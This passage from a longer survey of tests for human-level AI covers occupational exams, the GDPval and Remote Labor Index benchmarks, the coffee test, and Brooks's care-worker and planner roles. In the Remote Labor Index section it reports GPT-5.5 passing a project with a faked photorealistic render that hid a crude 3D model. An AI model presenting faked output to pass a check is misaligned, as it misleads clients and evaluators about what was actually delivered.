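Muehlhauser's proposal to use vocational exams would replace guesses about whole occupations with specific questions. In a chapter for the OECD, Dorsey and Oppler, of the Human Resources Research Organization in the United States, estimated that covering every occupation this way would take about 160,000 judgements. O*NET describes nearly 1,000 occupations, and a typical certification exam, the one for human resources managers, has 160 questions. Almost none of these judgements could be reused for another occupation.

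Dorsey and Oppler suggested choosing one occupation to represent each of O*NET's 23 job families or 16 career clusters. Using the clusters would reduce the number to about 2,560. They also wanted experts to rate more general activities that many occupations share. A precise test of one job reveals little about others, but a broad description of an ability that applies to many jobs leaves it unclear what a machine would have to do. They thought only trials could show the right level of detail.

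The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes a small 2022 study that tried something like this. The study used 13 tasks from German and American exams for six occupations: dental medical assistant, cosmetologist, nurse, office management assistant, technical product designer and specialist in metal technology. In July, 12 computer scientists rated how confident they were that current AI could carry out each task, from 0 per cent ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100 per cent ("Yes, AI can do it"), without having a machine take the exams.

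The experts' average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10 to 92 per cent, with high ratings for retrieving dental terms and low ones for setting a chemical wave in someone's hair. At least seven of the 12 experts agreed on nine of the tasks, judging that AI could do four and could not do five. They split on the other four. The OECD called seven out of 12 a full consensus, though it is only a narrow majority. The experts also differed widely in their general optimism, as one averaged 30 per cent across the tasks and another 73 per cent.

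Much of the disagreement may have arisen because the experts interpreted the tasks differently. One task asked for a three-dimensional computer model of a part without saying what the part was, so the experts had to guess. Tasks with short descriptions tended to get higher ratings than those with long ones, perhaps because a brief description leaves out the difficulties. In September, the OECD instead asked the experts to rate the abilities behind each task, using a set of 18 from the consultancy McKinsey, but the experts found the categories and scales confusing. The ratings soon went out of date, since both rounds took place before the release of ChatGPT. Dorsey and Oppler had pointed out that agreement among experts doesn't make them right, and that someone would eventually have to compare their judgements with what machines actually did.

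### GDPval

Since 2025 researchers have been making that comparison directly with paid-work benchmarks, which are tests built from samples of work that people were paid to do. One is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US output. Within each sector it includes about five occupations, chosen because they have the largest total wages among those that are mostly digital. An occupation counts as digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks are, with tasks weighted by importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

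People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations turned real work into 1,320 tasks, at least 30 for each occupation. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

Other professionals from the same occupation judged the work on a subset of 220 tasks. They saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a person. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The judges could sometimes have guessed which work came from a machine, since one company's models often used long dashes and Grok, made by xAI, occasionally mentioned its own name. The main score is the percentage of comparisons in which the machine's work was as good as the human's or better. Claude Opus 4.1, made by Anthropic, came first with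 47.6 per cent.

The pass mark matters here as much as it does for Nilsson's test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard gives a figure for wins alone and another for wins plus ties. Nilsson's "acceptable" would be more lenient than either. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to look at the tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost. Those experts rated about 29 per cent of the losing work as bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest as usable or even better than the human's. GPT-5's win rate was about 39 per cent, so it lost about 61 per cent of the time, and about 18 per cent of all its work was bad or catastrophic. On this rough calculation, a client could have used GPT-5's work on about four tasks in five, although it matched the professional on only two in five.

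A high score also doesn't translate directly into saved labour, because someone has to check the work. Let H be the time a professional needs for the task, R the time needed to review the machine's attempt, M the time the machine takes and w its win rate. If the professional redoes the task whenever the machine's attempt falls short, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster than a person, but at its win rate the expected time is about 360 minutes, so the professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5 per cent of the time, checking and redoing the work would have taken longer than never using the machine. Ignoring M, the machine saves time only if w is greater than R divided by H, or about 27 per cent.

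Scores have since risen, and in the team's updated results several models are above 50 per cent and the best wins or ties about 74 per cent of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own benchmarks, adapted the tasks and scores models in Elo points, which are also used to rank chess players. In September 2026 it scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56 per cent of the time. Astra took 24 steps per task, against Sol's 45. Elo points rank the models against each other but don't convert into the share of tasks on which a model matches a professional.

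### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. Mazeika and colleagues bought finished work from freelancers on the website Upwork instead of asking professionals to write tasks. They excluded projects that involved physical labour, needed contact with the client or couldn't be judged straight away, such as improving a website's search ranking. They ended up with 240 projects from an initial 550, including animations, architectural plans, product designs and audio editing. Each has the original brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

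Three evaluators each spend up to 20 minutes comparing the machine's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The machine passes if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a "reasonable client" would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost all the work fails. Two people who each passed one project in forty at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time.

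The best system in October 2025 was Manus, an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on a computer by itself. It completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, so weighting projects by their dollar value roughly halved its score. The weighting also moved GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4, which completed more projects (2.1 per cent against 1.7 per cent) but earned less ($858 against $1,180). Many of the failures were basic. About 18 per cent of the machines' submissions had corrupted files and 36 per cent were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

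By the middle of 2026 the best score was 15.8 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of this improvement came from a better set-up. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives a limit of $30 per task for the original agents. The new ones had at least $50, and Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it found the work acceptable or the budget ran out. A firm could use the same set-up, so the result is still real, but the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent doesn't measure the progress of the models alone.

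The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI. The automated judge, calibrated on earlier models, passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a photorealistic view of a bathroom. Its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, but a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

The top score jumped again in November 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on 10 November with 41.3 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8. The Center for AI Safety says the score is doubling every three months, but the article points out that a percentage can't keep doubling for long. It also warns against taking the result to mean that AI can do 41 per cent of all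 remote work.

### Why the two benchmarks disagreed

In the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 scored about 39 per cent on GDPval and 1.7 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Little of the gap comes from the pass rules, since both tests require the machine's work to be at least as good as a professional's, but the work itself is very different. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, and Mazeika and colleagues describe its tasks as the kinds that many professions share, such as writing and web search. The projects in their Remote Labor Index depend much more on seeing and hearing. For example, an architect's client expects images from different angles to show the same house, and the early agents were poor at checking this.

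Scores also depend on how much help the instructions give. GDPval's requests explain where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* makes a similar comparison using another benchmark, APEX. The latest models in early 2026 completed 64 to 78 per cent of its tasks in law, medicine, consulting and finance when each task was a fixed series of steps. When agents had to move between several applications and complicated files, the best agents succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent after several tries.

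Project length seems a less likely explanation. Win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index was no lower for projects that had taken people longer. A machine can fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person transcribes quickly, yet it may take only minutes to write code that would take a person hours.

Neither benchmark gives Nilsson's score, even for the occupations it covers. GDPval's list includes concierges and recreation workers, but the benchmark leaves out physical tasks and conversations with other people, which make up much of a concierge's work. A machine could win every comparison in GDPval and still be unable to do the job. Both benchmarks are also limited to work on a computer, so they leave 13 of Nilsson's 22 jobs untested.

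An employer's standard may also be higher than a client's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which had just completed 41 per cent of the freelance projects. Epoch AI is only one employer, and research institutes are probably stricter than most, but the people who set the tasks would have had to use the results.

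## The coffee test

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test what a machine can do with files, so they leave out manual work. The coffee test covers some of it by requiring a robot to make a cup of coffee in a home it has never entered before, which most adults could do easily.

### From a remark to a test

Steve Wozniak's remark appeared in the *PC World* interview "Three Minutes with Steve Wozniak" on 19 July 2007. Accounts of it differ slightly. Adams and colleagues wrote that he "expressed doubt" that such a robot would ever exist, while MIRI reported that he predicted we would never build one. MIRI took its quotation from a 2011 text by Adams and colleagues, so the familiar wording may be theirs and not Wozniak's. Later retellings are shorter. Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, a column for investors, wrote that Wozniak thought robots would "never" be able to make a cup of coffee.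 This version leaves out the unfamiliar house, which is what makes the task difficult. Without it, the prediction was already wrong in 2007, because vending machines had been making coffee for decades.

The remark became a test in discussions around a workshop on AGI research that the University of Tennessee hosted in Knoxville in October 2009. Adams and colleagues set out seven scenarios for assessing AGI. They thought the "Wozniak test" was demanding enough to serve as a "Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI", meaning general intelligence in a machine with a body. Ben Goertzel, one of the group, published a looser version in 2012, which MIRI quotes. His robot has to go into an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cabinet. Unlike the robot in the Wozniak test, it doesn't have to deal with anyone who lives there.

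### From the front door to the cup

The Wozniak test starts outside the front door of a typical house or flat, where the robot has to find a bell or knocker, or simply knock. This takes vision and some knowledge of front doors. The robot also needs social judgement to respond sensibly if it has knocked at the wrong house, nobody is in, or the householder doesn't want it there.

When someone answers, the robot has to explain itself and wait to be invited in. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. So the robot has to understand ordinary speech from a person who doesn't know which phrases work best.

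Next the robot has to find the kitchen. The householder might point or lead the way, so it must recognise gestures and know when to follow. It also has to avoid bumping into people, walls, furniture and pets. In the kitchen, it must find whatever coffee and equipment the household has, perhaps with the help of a remark like "the coffee's in that cabinet over there".

The robot then makes the coffee to the householder's taste. It has to plan the order of the brewing steps and the path of its arm, and adjust its movements as it pours from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup. Some of the equipment may be missing. A drip pot still works without its top, but a percolator doesn't, because it throws hot water up against the lid. Adams and colleagues suggest that a robot could work out this difference by simulating the physics, or learn it from having seen many pots.

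Finally, the robot has to serve the coffee in another room, which means carrying a full cup through a doorway without spilling it. The robot may ask questions at any stage, and sometimes has to, since it can't know how the householder takes her coffee, but nobody may help it physically.

Adams and colleagues thought the main advance would be coordinating all these abilities. In most robotics experiments, researchers define the problem in advance, but in the coffee test the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them".

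The protocol doesn't specify a time limit or the number of homes. A robot that takes three hours hasn't done what the householder asked for, even if the coffee is good. One success doesn't prove much, and even ten in a row could be luck, since a robot that would fail in a quarter of all homes has about one chance in eighteen of managing that.

### One chore and a whole list of jobs

Adams and colleagues made three claims for their test. The first was that it is a "single, special case" of Nilsson's employment test. This is roughly right, since housekeepers and home health aides, both in Nilsson's sample, may well make coffee in a client's kitchen. But coffee is a small part of their work, and a robot that could do nothing else could not do any of Nilsson's jobs. Baristas mostly make coffee, but they use the same machine every day in a café they know, so their job doesn't include the hardest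 part of the test.

If the coffee test is a special case of the employment test, a machine that fails the coffee test can't do every job on Nilsson's list. But passing doesn't prove that a machine can do the other jobs, and passing a "Turing test equivalent" would have to make that at least likely.

The same paper also gives the test a more modest role, as one of several milestones toward Nilsson's goal. Passing a milestone can't also show that the goal has been reached, unless only a generally intelligent robot could pass it. The paper argues that the coffee test meets this condition because it is so hard to cheat, a claim that is easier to judge after a look at what robots have done since.

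### Four recent robots

The closest match to the coffee-making part came from the University of Edinburgh. Its press release, *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), advertised a robot that can make coffee "in a busy kitchen". The researchers, Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues (2025), were more careful in *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks in unpredictable environments*, where they called their setting realistic but "reasonably constrained".

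Their robot was a single arm with seven joints. A user told it that he was tired, had friends coming for cake, and wanted a hot drink and a plate decorated with an animal. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 used the request and a camera image to break the job into steps. It then found suitable examples in a library of movement programs the researchers had prepared, and wrote the code to control the arm. A camera tracked the mug in case somebody moved it. A force sensor weighed the water as the arm poured, with an error of about 5 grams per 100 at slow speed.

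The arm found a mug, scooped the coffee and poured the water, so it met the brewing step and part of the search for supplies, but not the rest of the test. Safety limits kept its gripper inside a space 1.1 metres by 0.6 metres and one metre high, so it couldn't have looked for a kitchen or served anyone next door. The researchers had also told the system in advance how to handle the kettle, the spoon and the door handles. The system always identified the white cup under the experiment's normal conditions, but only about 20 per cent of the time when other objects hid 80 to 90 per cent of it, as they might in a crowded cupboard. The paper's main scores measure parts of the system, such as the accuracy of GPT-4's plans, rather than how often an attempt produced a cup of coffee.

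Sunday Robotics is developing a commercial robot called Memo, which TechSpot described making an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. Memo is about the size of a compact dishwasher and has two arms with pincer-like grippers. It moves only on wheels, so a few steps up to the front door would probably prevent it from completing the coffee test. Making an espresso meets the test's brewing step but doesn't show that Memo can cope with a stranger's house. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI, reports that the company's robot can handle cutlery and notes a claim that this skill transfers to houses it hasn't seen. But in February 2026 the robot was still in alpha testing and took at least four times as long as a person.

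HomeBody comes from researchers at Stanford and Caltech. The Berliner Zeitung reported in the autumn of 2026 that they had put a humanoid robot, a Unitree G1 about 1.3 metres tall, into a kitchen it had never seen. GPT-6 Astra controlled it from the cloud. The robot first explored the room with cameras and a laser scanner, and Astra decided where it should look. The system then built a simulated copy of the kitchen from the scans and used it as a memory of where things were.

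In one task, the robot had to collect bags of coffee on the kitchen island and throw away spoiled milk and juice. In the other, a person asked it to fetch some forgotten medicine without saying where it was. The system searched its stored images for the right drawer, and the robot opened it and handed over the tablets. Astra could use five skills, such as gripping and opening drawers. It chose what to do and where, and a gaming laptop computed the arm movements. If the hand missed, the robot tried another grip or a new position, and if that failed, Astra changed the plan.

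HomeBody searched an unfamiliar kitchen, which the Edinburgh arm didn't attempt, and it handled coffee but didn't make any. The team had shown only two tasks, both in one laboratory kitchen. The robot stood still while Astra was processing, its finger motors overheated with long use, and the published video of the drawer runs at up to 14 times normal speed.

In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) describe HALO, an Apple system that runs on the same model of robot. One program splits a request into subtasks, a second plans the next five seconds of movement, and a third uses a depth camera to adjust the joints 50 times a second. The researchers trained HALO on 300 hours of simulated movement in 1,000 computer-generated rooms, then tested six skills ten times each in six real home environments that nobody had scanned beforehand. The robot succeeded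 in 91 per cent of the 360 trials, with rates ranging from 85 per cent for sitting on a chair to 100 per cent for crouching under a table.

HALO has the strongest results of the four in unfamiliar homes, but it tests the least of the coffee-making task. The other skills were walking to a named object, crawling, pushing a box and stepping sideways through a half-open door, so the robot never picked anything up. The training rooms were living rooms, offices and bedrooms, with no kitchens. A walk counted as a success if the robot stopped within a metre of the object, which is too far to pick up a mug.

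The table compares the three research systems with the protocol.

| Step | Edinburgh arm | HomeBody | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock, explain itself and wait for an invitation | No | No | No |
| Work in an unfamiliar home | One kitchen built for the experiment | One unfamiliar kitchen, in a laboratory | Six unfamiliar home environments |
| Find the way around | No | Explored one kitchen | Walked to named objects and passed half-open doors |
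| Find the supplies | Found a mug | Found tablets in a drawer | No |
| Make the coffee | Yes | No | No |
| Serve it in another room | No | No | No |

HALO's longer tasks are a good reason not to add the columns together and conclude that the problem is nearly solved. When Hu and colleagues gave the robot sequences of two or three skills in one real environment, it completed 70 per cent of them. In several failures, it finished crouching with its head turned away from the next object and did not look around for it.

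If making coffee takes ten steps and the robot has a 91 per cent chance of completing each, independently of the others, it would finish only 0.91¹⁰, or about 39 per cent, of its attempts. To succeed nine times out of ten, it would need to complete each step about 99 per cent of the time. Its actual success rate may be lower than this calculation suggests, because HALO's sequences in simulation did worse than multiplying the separate rates would predict. One sequence of three skills succeeded 64 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted rate of about 87 per cent.

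If the robot noticed every failure and could try again once with the same chance of success, the success rate would rise to more than 99 per cent for each step and about 92 per cent for the whole job. HomeBody already retries a failed grip. But a robot can't retry after dropping the householder's only mug, and Rivière and Denain point out that mistakes in cooking often can't be undone because of the timing.

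### A ten-year-old's week of practice

Adams and colleagues also claimed that a ten-year-old could pass after a week of watching and practising in different homes, using different methods. They offered no study to support this, but it is easy to believe. The child would, however, start that week with ten years of experience with doors, cupboards and hot drinks.

Robots can now learn some chores with less practice than that, although usually in one place. Benjie Holson, a roboticist, set a series of household challenges for humanoid robots and expected the hardest to take a year or more. He told Scientific American that robots had done "basically almost all of them in the first three months". According to Rivière and Denain, the company Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of practice data for most of the challenges it attempted, and succeeded about 52 per cent of the time on average.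 One of its robots opened a lock with a key but did not show that it could open others, whereas a child who has learned to use one key can use nearly all of them.

Hu and colleagues measured how much a variety of homes matters by training HALO on different numbers of simulated rooms and testing how often it could sit on a chair in rooms it hadn't seen. It succeeded 43 per cent of the time after training in one room, 64 per cent after ten, 81 per cent after 100 and 84 per cent after 1,000. A child visiting one or two homes a day for a week would see about ten, as many as the rooms HALO needed to reach 64 per cent, but she can already sit on an unfamiliar chair without training.

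HomeBody's approach is closer to the child's, because its makers collected no training data in the new kitchen and relied on what Astra had already learned elsewhere. The weakness is in handling objects. The Berliner Zeitung also cited, second-hand, an evaluation by the non-profit RoboCurve in which Astra controlled two robot arms. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but completed a trickier task in only 2 of 20.

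### How hard it is to cheat

Adams and colleagues' third claim was that the test would be "extremely difficult to cheat". They argued that a team could give its robot a database of every coffee maker ever sold, but that programming the movements for each one, in every kitchen and with every kind of jar and tin, would be too expensive. The only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn, and such a robot could learn any similar household chore.

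The rule about the householder is a better safeguard than the argument about cost. Robotics teams often scan a room before testing in it. Hu and colleagues mention a system called VLK, whose makers ran all 120 of its real trials in two rooms that they had already scanned and used for training. A team can't do this in the home of someone it has no connection with. HomeBody's scan seems fair by comparison, because the robot looked round the kitchen by itself, though a householder might not want to wait for it.

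The protocol forbids physical help but doesn't mention a person steering the robot remotely. Rivière and Denain judged that one company's video of its robot watering plants didn't appear to show the robot acting on its own, and they report that another company used remote operators for many unusual cases. Anyone running the coffee test today would have to forbid remote control, or at least count how often it happened.

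The more doubtful part of the claim is that a robot able to pass could learn any similar chore. HALO works in new homes, but it can't learn new skills by itself. Hu and colleagues say a person still has to write the instructions and key poses for each new task. The Edinburgh arm also depended on a library of movements its makers had assembled. A company could build a dozen skills for the coffee test, including gripping, scooping, pouring, pressing buttons and carrying, and let a language model decide when to use each. Such a robot might make coffee in most homes but be unable to iron a shirt.

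A company could pass the test with a robot that combines a general planner with a small set of ready-made skills. This wouldn't be cheating in the usual sense, since the robot would really be finding its way round strange kitchens, and it could probably make tea and lay the table as well. But the company would not have built the general learner that Adams and colleagues thought the test required. They were right that a fixed script couldn't pass, but they underestimated how far a planner with ready-made skills could get.

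### Whether any robot has passed

No robot appears to have passed the full protocol by November 2026. A small online prediction market on the coffee test put the chance of a pass before 2029 at 56 per cent, and according to its description, no robot has passed yet. The test described there is much easier than the original because it leaves out the householder and the other room, so the market could pay out for a robot that Adams and colleagues would have failed.

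Rivière and Denain's review helps explain why nobody has managed the whole chore. They rated cooking simple meals as still at an early research stage, with few demonstrations that went beyond single skills. The best evidence of robots working in new homes came from folding laundry and tidying bedrooms. Even there, they listed learning to use unfamiliar appliances, which the coffee test requires, as an unsolved problem. They also found that household robots were two to ten times slower than people. This matters little for laundry, which a robot can fold while its owner is out, but more for coffee, which someone is waiting to drink.

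### Does human-level AI need a body?

Adams and colleagues called their test one for "embodied" AGI, which left open the possibility of a general intelligence without a body. People disagree about whether general intelligence needs a body partly because some are asking whether a machine can become intelligent without one, while others are asking whether a machine without one should count as human-level.

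Mon-Williams and colleagues make the case that intelligence depends on having a body. They describe a growing consensus that human attention, memory, language and learning are closely tied to how the body interacts with its surroundings. If that is right, a machine that never handles anything may lack some aspects of intelligence, though they call this an untested conjecture. They also ask whether Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, should have been able to move its own pieces if it was truly intelligent. This is less persuasive, because a paralysed player who calls out her moves is no worse at chess.

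HomeBody is some evidence against the conjecture. According to the Berliner Zeitung, OpenAI promoted Astra mainly as a model that operates computers and hardly mentioned robots. Yet Astra could work out where to look for tablets in an unfamiliar kitchen and what to do when the robot's hand missed. It may have learned a lot about kitchens from text written by people, who do have bodies. HALO also complicates the argument, because it learned to move in a simulation, and the program that generated its practice movements had learned from human motion. Both systems suggest that a machine can learn much of what it needs from people's physical experience, but neither shows that a mind could develop with no link to anyone's body.

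Adams and colleagues also described a test that doesn't require a body. They imagined an agent that joins a real high school class through a virtual world on a big screen. It has to make progress like a human student and get on with its classmates, but it doesn't have to recognise speech, process video or keep its balance. Hidden staff can do the perceiving for it if necessary. They allowed for adding the physical abilities later. Their final goal was a system with "the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities", which a machine could arguably have without being able to handle objects.

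This fits badly with Nilsson's goal, which they also adopted, since most of his sample jobs require physical presence. If human-level AI means a machine that can do what people in general can do, a machine that can't work in a kitchen isn't human-level, however clever it is. It needs to be able to use a body, though not to have one of its own.

Poor hardware shouldn't count against the AI, though. When the motors in HomeBody's fingers overheated, that wasn't evidence about Astra's intelligence. Testers could tell hardware failures from software failures by having a person steer the same robot remotely, seeing only what its cameras see. If the person can make the coffee and the AI can't, the fault is in the software. If the person can't make it either, the robot needs better hands before anyone can use it to test intelligence.

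## The robot student, the care worker and the logistics planner

Even the full coffee test would probably be over within an hour, but three other proposals would keep a machine in one human role for years. Ben Goertzel, who helped to turn Wozniak's remark into the coffee test, proposed the role of university student. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and founder of several robot companies, proposed the roles of care worker for an old person and planner of facilities such as hospital wards.

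### A robot that earns a degree

In a 2012 statement quoted by MIRI, Goertzel said he would accept that someone had created AGI once a robot could enrol at a university, "take classes in the same way as humans" and get its degree. A year earlier, in the interview *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), he had complained that most AI researchers built systems for a single, precisely defined task and environment. He said anyone aiming at human-level AI had to think about a broader set of tasks and environments. A university already provides that range, since its students write essays, work in laboratories, argue in seminars and cope with changes to the timetable. It also has examiners and pass marks.

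A degree requires a candidate to keep up for three or four years in courses that build on one another, while an exam shows what the candidate can do on one morning. A team could write a separate program for each exam, but Goertzel's robot would have to use its first-year mathematics in its second-year physics.

Goertzel didn't name a subject in his one sentence, though philosophy and nursing would need very different robots. He didn't say whether an online university counts, which would make the body unnecessary, or how much the builders may help between classes. He also didn't require the robot to start out ignorant, which matters more now than in 2012. Human students arrive without the knowledge and leave with it, which shows that they can learn. A language model has probably read the textbooks before it enrols, so it could get a degree without learning anything. As with Nilsson's list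 of jobs, the fairest check would use something new, such as a language invented for the purpose.

A robot took a university course in 2017. Axios' *This robot went to college* (2017) reported that Bina48, a conversational robot, had joined 31 human classmates in a 16-week course on the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California and earned a grade of "superior quality". It did all the assignments, joined discussions over Skype and took part in the exam, according to MediaPost's *Robot Completes College Course*. But William Barry, who taught the course, had worked with the robot's developers to prepare it, and Inside Higher Ed reported that he had suggested the course himself. Bina48 completed one course, whereas an American bachelor's degree usually takes about forty, most of them with teachers who haven't coached the student beforehand.

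### Language models and university exams

Language models have since passed exams under stricter conditions. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, copied ChatGPT's answers by hand onto an exam sheet and had it marked blind alongside 200 students' papers. ChatGPT narrowly passed with 20.5 out of 40, and they found that GPT-4 would have matched the average student. Kortemeyer (2023), in *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, tested ChatGPT on the assessments of a whole course and concluded that it would narrowly pass, though it made many beginner's mistakes.

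*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) made the same kind of comparison for many courses at once. On 72 computer science questions, the model scored 54 per cent with a plain prompt and 79 per cent when the researchers counted its best answer to each question from several ways of prompting. A student couldn't pick the best answers this way without already knowing which were right.

These results are two or three years old, and current models would almost certainly score higher, but better answers would not be enough for a degree. *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?* (2024) describes a module that is half mathematics and half laboratory work. Students must pass both halves, so ChatGPT would have failed the module even with perfect mathematics. An AI agent of 2026 could probably hand in its own essays, since agents now complete some freelance projects by themselves. It would need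 a robot for the laboratory work, one that can use equipment it hasn't seen before, and household robots still can't reliably use unfamiliar kitchen appliances.

Brooks doubted that exam results should count for much. In his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, he recalled that a program by James Slagle had beaten MIT undergraduates on a calculus exam in 1961. The program had none of the wider competence that examiners assume in a person who passes. Brooks was "supremely confident" that it would take more than fifty years for any AI program to meet the requirements for an MIT degree, and the required swimming test was only one of his reasons.

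His argument is sounder than his forecast. Slagle's program could only do calculus, whereas the same language model can answer questions in biology, chemistry and computer science. This range is better evidence of general ability than one exam, but it doesn't show that the model could get through four years as a student.

### The care worker

Brooks wanted to replace the Turing test with something that "stupid chat bots" couldn't do well at. He set out two roles in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*. The first is a robot that helps an old man called Rodney stay in his own home and might live with him for ten or twenty years.

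At first the robot mostly tidies up and fetches things from high shelves. It has to put a used tissue from the floor in the bin, but not a sock. Later it cooks, helps Rodney in and out of bed, and supports him in the bathroom. Lifting him is easier when he and the robot can talk, but his speech gets worse as he needs more lifting. He may ask for "the red thing over there" because he can't remember the word for it.

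The robot must also be able to tell a relative from a delivery driver, and it might need to warn Rodney's daughter that his medicine is making him cranky today. Sometimes it should let Rodney do things for himself so that he stays more active. Brooks imagines the robot noticing a problem, such as wet pyjamas, while helping Rodney out of bed, and Rodney asking it not to tell his children or his doctor. An early robot would follow a fixed rule, but Brooks expects one with human-level intelligence to weigh Rodney's privacy against his interests and explain its decision.

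### The logistics planner

Brooks's second role, the logistics planner, is an office job that doesn't require a body. The machine has to plan a new dialysis ward for an existing hospital, including the layout, equipment, staffing and opening hours. The client discusses the plan with it and sends it documents, but doesn't mention everything that matters. The machine has to work out for itself, for example, that visitors will get bored, that cleaners need a way in, and that bad traffic could make several patients late on the same day for treatment they can't do without. It also has to defend the important requirements when the hospital wants to cut costs, and explain its choices to an insurer.

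Brooks also assumes that nobody has ever designed a dialysis ward before, so the planner can't learn the job from thousands of examples. A reader objected under the essay that people often design new things badly at first and improve them later, so a planner that got the ward right the first time would be better than human. Testers today would have to choose a kind of facility that doesn't exist yet, since language models have almost certainly read about dialysis wards.

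### The abilities each role needs

Brooks said he picked two occupations to make a murky question concrete, and that he could equally well have chosen others. Pairing a physical role with an office role helps separate the abilities that depend on a body from those that both machines need. His essay lists seven things that were hard for AI in 2018, five of which apply directly to the two roles.

| Ability | Care worker | Logistics planner |
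|---|---|---|
| Seeing and hearing as people do | To find the "red thing" in poor light | To understand the world that people live in |
| Handling objects | To fold clothes and put a person to bed | Not needed |
| Reading with common sense | To follow assembly instructions | To use the client's documents |
| Working out what has gone wrong | To notice that the toilet isn't flushing and call the right person | To find faults in its own design by simulating it |
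| Relating movement to maps | To judge where Rodney can walk or use a wheelchair | To predict how people would move round an unbuilt ward |

The sixth ability is forming a bond with people. Brooks considered it the most speculative, but his student Cynthia Breazeal had already built Kismet, a robot head that drew visitors into something like a conversation while uttering nonsense syllables. People may bond with a care robot long before it can care for them well.

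The seventh is writing and debugging computer programs, which Brooks included partly for fun. He thought machines were "about as far away as it is possible to be" from understanding ordinary code. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he praised the rapid evolution of coding assistants and called it real progress in a narrow field. His list is therefore a better guide to what the roles require than to how long machines will take to acquire those skills.

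### Progress by 2026

Every January, Brooks reviews predictions he made at the start of 2018. One was that a robot able to give old people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would not arrive before 2028. In the January 2026 review he reported that a few laboratories had demonstrated single tasks, but he saw no general solution coming. He thought no current robot could sense and control force well enough to support a person safely. Lightweight humanoid robots are too weak to hold someone up, and by his estimate the danger a walking robot poses to the person beside it rises roughly with the cube of its weight.

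Brooks was blunter in mid-2026, when he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had a demonstration of even one of these tasks that "works again and again". He declared his prediction correct 18 months early. He isn't a neutral judge, because he is marking his own forecasts and his current company sells a different kind of robot. He also dismissed the homes in humanoid demonstrations as film sets. That seems unfair to Apple's HALO, which was tested in real homes, though it never picked up an object or a person.

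Both roles also require a machine to remember what has happened over months and years. Brooks expected products that could converse with long-term context by 2025, and now says he was too optimistic. He thinks language models would need a memory of past events and probably continuous updating.

Brooks made no dated prediction about the logistics planner. The closest recent evidence is the Remote Labor Index, which includes architectural plans but leaves out the hardest parts of the planner's job, such as dealing with the client.

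### What years of service reveal

Some failures are too rare to appear in a short trial. Helping Rodney into and out of bed takes two lifts a day, or 7,300 in ten years. Suppose the robot drops him once in every 10,000 lifts, on average. It would have a 99 per cent chance of getting through a demonstration of 100 lifts without an accident, but about a 52 per cent chance of dropping him at least once in ten years.

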